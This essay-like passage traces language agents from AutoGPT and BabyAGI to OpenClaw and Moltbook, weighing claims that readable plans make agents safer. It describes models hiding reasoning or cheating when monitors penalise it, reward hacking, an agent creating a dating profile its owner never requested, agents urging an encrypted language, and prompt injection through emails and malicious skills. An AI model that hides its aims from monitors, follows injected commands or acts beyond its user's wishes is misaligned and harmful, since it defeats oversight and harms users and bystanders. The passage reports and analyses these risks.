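The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were more optimistic still in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). They welcomed such agents because they store their goals and plans as sentences that people can read. Their examples include AutoGPT and BabyAGI, but they concentrate on Smallville, a simulated town where language models controlled the residents. One resident woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking for votes.

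Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compared these agents with ones trained by reinforcement learning, where a programmer has to express the goal as a mathematical reward. In one experiment, researchers tried to train an agent to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's bottom face. The agent learned to flip the red brick over instead. They argued that a user could simply tell a language agent to put the red bricks on the blue ones, and the model would not treat flipping them as success.

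An agent trained with a correct reward can still learn the wrong goal. One agent that practised opening chests where keys were scarce kept collecting keys even when it had more than it needed. A language agent, by contrast, can read that keys are for opening chests. If it planned something dangerous, a person or another program could read the plan and stop it.

To show how much this might matter, they started from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate that, if people develop AGI, there is about a 10% chance that loss of control will cause an existential catastrophe (one that permanently ruins humanity's future). Each probability below also assumes that the steps above it have happened.

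| Step | Carlsmith | Larger reduction | Smaller reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some systems seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| This permanently disempowers humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

They believed the risk should fall by roughly a factor of ten. Their two examples reduce it by factors of about 200 and 5, depending on the number they use for a "very substantial" reduction. The table shows how strongly they held this view but is not independent evidence for it.

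An agent's written plan shows what it is trying to do only if the plan directs its actions. A model with aims of its own might write an innocent plan and work towards something else. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought this unlikely because nobody tells the model that its output controls an agent, so it has no reason to mislead. That was not true of AutoGPT, whose prompt told the model to make its decisions independently and asked it for the next command. They also argued that because the model's weights do not change during a run, it would have to store any long-term plan in the agent's memory, where people could find it. This argument is stronger, although a model with a stable hidden aim might work out the same plan again at each call without storing it.

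A model can also give a misleading account of its reasoning without any hidden aim. Researchers had shown that if a prompt hinted at an answer, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes argued for that answer without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that agents would not receive biased prompts, and that GPT-4 did not make the same errors when they tried it. But AutoGPT filled its prompts with web pages and the model's own earlier guesses, any of which could bias the next reply.

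AutoGPT's code ran only the command, and nothing in it made the command follow from the written thoughts. In stevenic's transcript, the command conflicted with the thoughts, so someone who read only the thoughts would have been wrong about what the agent was going to do.

Research since 2025 partly supports the premise. Newer models often write out long reasoning before they act, and this reasoning frequently reveals what they are about to do, especially on tasks too hard to do without it. Automated monitors that read the reasoning have caught models cheating. But models still leave out things that influenced their answers, and training that penalises suspicious reasoning can teach a model to hide it and keep cheating. An agent's written plan is therefore useful evidence, but a harmless-looking plan does not prove that the agent is harmless.

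Inchul Yum raised another objection in 2024, arguing that making these agents easier to control also helps malicious users, so progress on alignment could make the world less safe overall. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had deliberately set malicious use aside. ChaosGPT, whose maker gave it a destructive goal in plain English, is therefore not a counterexample to their claim, but it does illustrate an important risk that the claim doesn't cover.

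In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini agreed that there might be hard trade-offs but rejected Yum's conclusion. He argued that many of the harms on Yum's list, such as wider surveillance, would probably come from AI progress whether or not anyone solved alignment. Yum's list also omitted catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, although preventing it was the main reason to want such agents.

Kirk-Giannini kept the original claim about loss of control, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini softened their description of the agents. On the Alignment Forum, they wrote that language agents "have desires and beliefs". In the journal version, they wrote that the agents "function as though they have" them, and explained in a footnote that the argument works either way.

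### Ability added after the test

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also suggested that the safest path might be to give agents better memory and tools while leaving the language model at about GPT-4's level. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) gave a reason for caution about this approach, since such additions can make a model more capable after its developer has tested it.

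They reviewed five kinds of improvement: tools, prompts, scaffolding, ways of choosing between several answers, and better data for further training. It is hard to say whether ten extra points on a maths test are worth more than ten on a programming test, so they converted both into extra training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. Suppose that a model trained with compute $C$ gets a certain score, and that scaffolding raises its score to $p^*$. If a model without the scaffolding would need compute $C'$ to reach $p^*$, then

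$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 inside an agent called LATS did better on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, than GPT-4 did when given a few worked examples in its prompt. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about ten times GPT-3.5's, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than tenfold. LATS generated five possible next steps at each of up to eight stages and had the model reflect on every one, which took about $8 \times 5 \times 2 = 80$ times as much computation as a single answer.

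Most of the improvements they studied had a gain above 5, and the further training some needed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Few organisations could afford the estimated $50 million in computation used to train GPT-4, but many more people could afford to run 80 calls for each problem.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single figure. They calculated that using LATS instead of ReAct on the question-answering test HotpotQA was equivalent to increasing compute about 400 times. GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 by 15 points with about ten times the compute, and LATS had beaten ReAct by 39 points, so they took $10^{39/15} \approx 400$. They called this estimate very uncertain because it assumes that a trend drawn through two data points continues far beyond them.

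The measure also cannot be applied to much of what AutoGPT did. A bare language model cannot open a web page however much training it gets, so there is no $C'$ to put in the formula. For this reason, the researchers gave no figure for many of the agents they reviewed.

They were still firm that testers should use the best scaffolding available before a model's release and treat the result as the least the model can do. Developers should also leave a "safety buffer" by adding protections before a model reaches the level that worries them. If a developer expects scaffolding to improve a model on some dangerous task as much as ten times the compute would, it should protect the model as if it had used that much compute, at least for that task. Anthropic had adopted a simpler buffer. It counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and considered a threshold met if the model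 passed half the tasks.

On this view, ARC's finding that early versions of GPT-4 were ineffective at replicating showed only what those versions could do in ARC's loop. Davidson and colleagues thought developers might need a smaller buffer if they monitored how people used a model through the API and intervened when something looked dangerous. They also warned that rules triggered by large training runs would not cover improvements that builders made after training.

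AutoGPT's record seems to count against them, since its scaffolding gave GPT-4 little or no help on GAIA. If GPT-4 could not plan a long task or notice its own mistakes, adding commands would not give it those abilities. Herd's later review, which emphasises specialised training, suggests the same.

But AutoGPT's poor performance did not show the limit of what a better program could do, since Huang and colleagues' own agent did far better with the same model. LATS also had an advantage that AutoGPT usually lacked, because it worked on programming problems and could test its code by running it.

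A simplified calculation shows how both sides can be right. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the program can recognise a correct answer, then the chance of solving the problem in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

If a model has a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt, a program that makes 40 attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Repetition can therefore make a rare success likely, but if the model never gives the right answer, the chance stays at zero however many attempts the program makes.

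Testers can't easily tell a rare ability from a missing one, because a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will fail 100 times in a row about 90% of the time.

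## The same design with stronger models

AgentGPT's builders gave up on general-purpose agents about three months after they launched one. Shrestha (2023), in *Reworkd Raises $1.25M in Pre-Seed Funding*, wrote that he and his co-founders had quickly realised such a tool "wasn't feasible with today's LLM capabilities". He blamed the models rather than AgentGPT's code, and the much stronger models released over the next three years make it possible to check whether he was right.

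### What became of the 2023 projects

AgentGPT's builders talked to users for months and went through millions of queries before changing course. They found that many companies wanted an easier way to collect data from large numbers of websites, so their company, Reworkd, built a product that did only that. Language models wrote the data-extraction code and repaired it when a site changed, and people verified all the code and output. *Reworkd Raises Seed Round, Bringing Total Funding to $4M+* (Shrestha, 2024) reports that the company raised another $2.75 million in July 2024. Reworkd later announced that it would close the product on 6 February 2025. AgentGPT's last release was in November 2023. Chakrabarti records that Reworkd archived the code on 28 January 2026.

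AutoGPT attracted more money. In October 2023 Richards's company announced it had raised $12 million. Redpoint's *AutoGPT* confirms that the venture capital firm invested that year, and AI Engineer's *AutoGPT* says the company hired most of the people who maintained the code.

A year later the company changed what it meant by an agent. Richards (2024), in *Introducing the AutoGPT Platform*, defined one as "an automated workflow that you design" for a specific task. The user builds it from blocks that each perform one action, such as connecting to an email service, calling a language model or testing a condition. Such an agent might not use AI at all. Richards promised "specific constraints that guarantee reliable and predictable task execution", which is very different from promising a program that would achieve whatever goal the user set. He also put the new platform's code under a licence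 that forbids competing products, though most of the repository kept its MIT licence.

Nakajima instead archived the original BabyAGI in September 2024 and gave its name to a new experiment, a program that writes its own tools. He wrote in the README, which Ecosyste.ms copied, that his attempts to extend the first version had convinced him to "build the simplest thing that can build itself".

If a user asks the new BabyAGI to find today's sports score and email it to someone, the program checks whether it already has a function for the job. If it doesn't, the model breaks the job into small reusable functions, writes them and stores them in a database. Another feature writes functions before a user requests them. For example, given a short description of a salesperson and the number three, it generates three tasks that a salesperson might want done and writes functions for them.

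Nakajima warned that these features might not work as intended and that the code was not for production use. When Ecosyste.ms last checked the project, in May 2025, nobody had changed its code for six months.

### Fewer decisions, longer hours

Reworkd and AutoGPT both took decisions away from the model. The arithmetic of long tasks shows what they stood to gain. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a ten-step job about 60% of the time. If a builder fixes the order in advance and leaves the model only two steps, while ordinary code performs the other eight with 99.9% reliability, the success rate becomes

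$$0.95^2 \times 0.999^8 \approx 90\%.$$

The builder loses flexibility in exchange. A workflow that checks headphone prices every morning can't look up a review's date unless someone has added a block for that.

AutoGPT's new agents left fewer choices to the model but ran for longer with nobody watching. The 2023 program chose its own steps but usually ran while its user sat at the keyboard. Richards advertised the new agents as cloud-based assistants that could "run indefinitely" and start work when an event triggered them.

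By August 2026 the company had given some of the planning back to the model. AI Engineer describes a feature named AutoPilot that turns a plain-English request into an agent, while a visual builder lets the user inspect each step. In November 2026 AutoGPT was advertising a team of "AI experts" with a coordinator named Otto, and it kept the visual builder for customers who wanted precise control. Its connections to other services included PayPal invoices and a Stripe wallet for agents' payments, whereas the 2023 program had no commands for handling money, although it aimed to run businesses.

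This history fits Shrestha's diagnosis fairly well. Two of the three teams narrowed their products when models were weak, and the one that survived as a business widened its product again after models improved. But companies also change products because investors and customers want something else, so tests of the models are better evidence.

### How long a task the models could finish

METR, which tested early versions of GPT-4 when it was called ARC Evals, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it, however quickly the agent works.

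Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure. METR runs each model about eight times on each of more than a hundred software tasks, and has people do the tasks to find out how long they take. It then fits a logistic curve, which relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. One way to write such a curve is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the human completion time, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$ the fraction is one half. An 80% success rate requires $(t/h)^{\beta} = 1/4$, so if $\beta$ were 1, the agent would reach 80% only on tasks a quarter as long as its 50% horizon.

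GPT-4's 50% horizon was 3.5 minutes, according to METR's January 2026 figures. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, reached 214 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR evaluated in March 2026, reached at least 16 hours, or two working days. The horizon grew more than 270-fold in three years.

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the last figure is a lower bound at the edge of what the test can measure. When an agent succeeds on most of the longest tasks, there is little evidence of where it would start to fail. METR also corrected its statistical model in March 2026, which reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%, a small change compared with a 270-fold increase.

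The figures apply to software tasks, and an agent still fails half of the tasks at its horizon length. Agents can also check software more easily than most other work, so a model with a 16-hour horizon may still make mistakes on a simple task outside software, such as planning a campfire singalong.

METR ran most models in the same scaffolding, which helps show whether the model or the program had limited the 2023 agents. Epoch AI notes that METR modified the scaffolding slightly for two OpenAI models, o1 and o1-preview. Because the surrounding code barely changed, most of the improvement must have come from the models.

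A rough conversion shows how much more reliable the models became. It assumes that each minute of an expert's work is one step and that every step has the same chance $p$ of going right. A model that completes half of the tasks that take an expert 3.5 minutes then has $p = 0.5^{1/3.5} \approx 0.82$, and one that completes half of the 16-hour tasks has $p = 0.5^{1/960} \approx 0.9993$. The chance of an unrepaired error per minute of work falls from 18% to less than 0.1%. These numbers only illustrate the size of the change, because METR's logistic curve does not assume a constant error rate. They also don't separate making fewer errors from repairing more of them.

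### A hundred lines of code

Researchers at Princeton and Stanford, already known for SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems from GitHub, found in 2025 that a strong model needs very little scaffolding. The core of their mini-SWE-agent is about 100 lines of Python, roughly the length of BabyAGI.

The program gives the model one tool, the computer's command line. It sends the model the whole history of the run, extracts a shell command from the reply, runs it, adds the output to the history and repeats until the model submits its work. It has no vector memory, task list or sub-agents. It also has no separate commands for reading and writing files, because the command line does both.

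The researchers reported that mini-SWE-agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, solved about 65% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. This score probably overstates the agent's ability somewhat. The problems and their solutions were public, so the model may have seen some of them in training, and each problem came with a written description of the fault, which is more than AutoGPT's users usually supplied. Still, a loop simpler than AutoGPT's was doing useful programming. In Huang and colleagues' tests, LangChain's plain loop had already performed almost as well as their specialised agent once both ran on Claude 3 Opus.

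The models had become more intelligent in general, but developers had also trained them for this kind of work. Once models had learned to call tools, builders could delete most of the code that AutoGPT had needed to repair malformed replies. Developers also trained models to reason through long problems before answering, which Herd later thought he had underestimated in 2023.

The context window had grown too. By November 2023, GPT-4 Turbo could take in 128,000 tokens. Under AutoGPT's own rules for filling the prompt, with 600 tokens per cycle, that window would have held

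$$\frac{128{,}000 - 1{,}000 - 2{,}500}{600} \approx 207$$

cycles, compared with seven for the original GPT-4. This would have removed one cause of repeated searches and forgotten songs, at a price. A full prompt cost about $1.27 at every step, and having a fact in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model uses it.

Shrestha was mostly right, since later models could do far more with simpler code around them. But model developers had also taken over part of the agent builders' work by training models to use tools, plan and recover from errors.

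### OpenClaw

In November 2025, the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published a personal assistant named Warelay. After several name changes, it became OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. It is the closest successor to AutoGPT in design and popularity.

OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer and sends requests to an outside language model. The user writes to it in a messaging app such as Signal, Telegram or Discord, as if to a human assistant. The model chooses actions, and the program carries them out and sends the results back to the model.

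| | AutoGPT, spring 2023 | OpenClaw, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the program runs | User's computer | User's computer |
| Model | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 | User's choice, including Claude, GPT and DeepSeek models |
| How the user gives instructions | Name, role and up to five goals in a terminal | Messages in a chat app |
| Typical access | Web, local files, Twitter | Email, calendars, messages and other accounts |
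| Extensions | Plugins written in code | "Skills", folders with written instructions |
| Isolation from the computer | Recommended for some tasks | Available, but off by default |

A skill is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md, with instructions for the model on how to do a particular job and which tools to call. OpenClaw comes with some skills, and users can install others. People can write some skills without programming, since the instructions are ordinary text.

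OpenClaw needs broad permissions to be useful. To rearrange a meeting and tell the other people, for example, it needs access to the user's calendar and email. AutoGPT's users had complained that it wrote about tasks without doing them, but OpenClaw acted through its users' own accounts, so its actions could affect colleagues, customers and strangers. Small businesses and freelancers used it to research sales prospects and audit websites, much as people had tried to do with BabyAGI.

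OpenClaw had 247,000 stars and 47,700 forks on GitHub by 2 March 2026, just over three months after Steinberger published it. Six weeks later, Star History recorded 183,400 stars for AutoGPT, which had been out for three years. As in 2023, these figures measure interest rather than success.

Falling prices also made it practical to leave an agent running. Suppose an agent wakes every 30 minutes to look for something to do, and sends the model 7,000 tokens each time. That is 1,440 calls in 30 days. At GPT-4's 2023 price, the input alone would have cost about $302, even if the agent never found any work. At $3 per million tokens, the price of Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, it would cost about $30.

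### A dating profile its owner did not ask for

Jack Luo, a computer science student, told his OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do and to connect to websites built for agents. He later found that it had created a profile for him on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site where agents act for their owners. The agent was already screening possible matches. Luo had not explicitly told it to do this, and he said the profile did not represent him authentically.

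Luo's agent had arguably followed its instructions. Exploring agent websites could include joining one, and the reported instructions didn't rule out dating. AutoGPT also had to guess what a goal left out, but its guesses usually produced a bad file on the user's disk, whereas Luo's agent could act on its guess in public and in his name.

Websites had also changed. AutoGPT often got stuck on pages designed for people, whereas MoltMatch was designed for agents and was presumably easy for one to join. Some of the apparent gain in ability by 2026 came from services being easier for agents to use.

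This could also harm people who had no agent, and so no settings to change. Agence France-Presse looked at prominent MoltMatch profiles and found at least one that used photos of a Malaysian model without her consent. Commentators pointed out that it is hard to say who is responsible when an agent with wide access goes beyond what its user intended. AutoGPT's disclaimer had assigned responsibility to the user, which would be of little help to the woman in the photos.

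### What the security researchers found

An OpenClaw agent reads text from strangers, including emails and web pages, and that text enters the same prompt as the user's instructions. An attacker can exploit this by hiding a command in that text, which is called prompt injection. For example, an email might contain the sentence "forward the last ten messages to this address". If the model treats it as an instruction from the user, the program sends the messages.

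AutoGPT had the same weakness, but an attacker could gain less from an agent that had only a folder of files and a Twitter account. A stronger model may be better at detecting a trick, but if it is fooled, it is also better at carrying out what the attacker wants.

Attackers could also use skills, because installing one adds its author's text to the agent's prompt. Cisco's security team tested a third-party skill and found that it sent the user's data elsewhere and injected instructions into the prompt without the user noticing. The team also found that the site where people shared skills did too little to keep malicious ones out.

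An OpenClaw maintainer known as Shadow warned people who could not use a command line that the project was "far too dangerous" for them to use safely. In 2023, AutoGPT was hard to install, which unintentionally kept many such people from using it.

OpenClaw 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, made installation faster and easier. The Register criticised the new version because it stored passwords and API keys unencrypted and left the sandbox, an isolated area for running untrusted code, switched off by default. It also let several people share a session without separating their access to files or the network. VentureBeat suggested that companies might prefer NanoClaw, an alternative built around isolation. Builders can therefore make the same basic design less dangerous, but users have to choose the safer program or turn on the sandbox.

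Developers' own agents also caused serious incidents in 2026, so these problems were not peculiar to hobbyists' code.

### Moltbook

On 28 January 2026, the day Reworkd archived AgentGPT, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a forum that people could read but where only agents were supposed to post. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw. Schlicht said agents returned about every half hour to read and reply.

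The posts drew attention because many were about consciousness, religion or the agents' relations with humans. One agent urged others to invent an encrypted language. Andrej Karpathy, who had helped make AutoGPT famous, called the site one of the most incredible "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent things" he had seen. He later called it "a dumpster fire" and warned people not to run the software on their computers.

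It is doubtful how much of this the agents did on their own. Journalists traced several prominent accounts to people with something to promote, and CNBC reported that people appeared to direct individual posts and comments. A Wired reporter posted on the site himself by copying the commands that agents used. The programmer Simon Willison thought the agents were imitating science fiction from their training data, but he still took the site as evidence that agents had become much more powerful in the preceding months.

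The number of agents was also misleading. In February the security company Wiz found a key in the site's public code that gave anyone access to its database, which contained 1.5 million login tokens for agents and 35,000 email addresses. The 1.5 million agents belonged to only 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. By June the site claimed about 2.9 million registered agents, but only 7% had a verified human owner.

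Another flaw, which 404 Media had reported on 31 January, let anyone take control of any agent on the site. Schlicht took Moltbook offline, repaired it and reset every agent's key. He had said that he "didn't write one line of code" for the site and had directed an AI assistant to build it. Chatbots could help a beginner write a small agent in 2023, and by 2026 an AI assistant could build a service for more than a million agents, though this one had security flaws.

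Like ChaosGPT, Moltbook produced alarming text that people had at least partly prompted, and it attracted far more attention than its actions justified. But an instruction hidden in a Moltbook post could reach agents that had access to their owners' email and files, while a ChaosGPT tweet could do little more than offend its readers.

### How companies and governments responded

In January 2026 OpenClaw was called Clawdbot, after an earlier assistant that Steinberger had named after Claude. Anthropic complained about its trademark, and Steinberger renamed the project Moltbot on 27 January. He did not like that name and changed it to OpenClaw three days later. The complaint did not affect what the program could do, and people could still run it with Claude.

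Steinberger, who built OpenClaw, announced on 14 February that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would take charge of the project. Earlier that month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that Moltbook might be a passing fad but OpenClaw was not. OpenAI gained Steinberger's experience and perhaps some influence over the project, but no control over copies of the program, because OpenClaw has the same permissive MIT licence that AutoGPT had in 2023. Users could still connect it to models from OpenAI's competitors, and the foundation later released version 2.0.

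China's government did more to restrict use. In March 2026 it moved to stop state agencies, state-owned companies and banks from running OpenClaw on office computers, citing the risk of leaked or deleted data. An employer can enforce such a rule more easily than a model developer can, because it controls the machines and can check what is on them. The rule did not cover the public, and at the time several local governments were offering support to companies that built on OpenClaw. Tencent and Z.ai announced services based on OpenClaw.

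Other large companies worked on similar products or bought related ones. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May the company was testing a desktop program based on OpenClaw. Google was reportedly working on a similar agent. Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March and moved the Moltbook team into its AI division. These steps did not limit what people could do with OpenClaw at home.

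### Switching models

A model developer could still try to stop OpenClaw by refusing its requests, but refusal would have less effect than in 2023, when builders had no good substitute for GPT-4. OpenClaw's users could choose among Claude, GPT and DeepSeek models, and Chinese programmers had adapted the program to work with DeepSeek and local messaging apps. If Anthropic had cut off every OpenClaw user, many could have kept using the program by entering another company's API key.

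AutoGPT had also become easier to move between models. In November 2026 it listed connections to OpenAI, Anthropic and OpenRouter, a service that provides many companies' models through one API. It also listed Ollama, which runs open models on the user's own computer, much as Nathan Benaich had expected in 2023. A user with a local model needs no account, and no developer can revoke access to a copy already on the user's disk.

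Switching to a weaker model still has drawbacks, because it makes more mistakes over a long task and may be easier to manipulate with a hidden instruction. Developers of the strongest models therefore keep some influence over what these agents can do, especially on difficult work. But to stop people from running capable agents at all, the leading developers would have to act together and stop releasing models that anyone can download.
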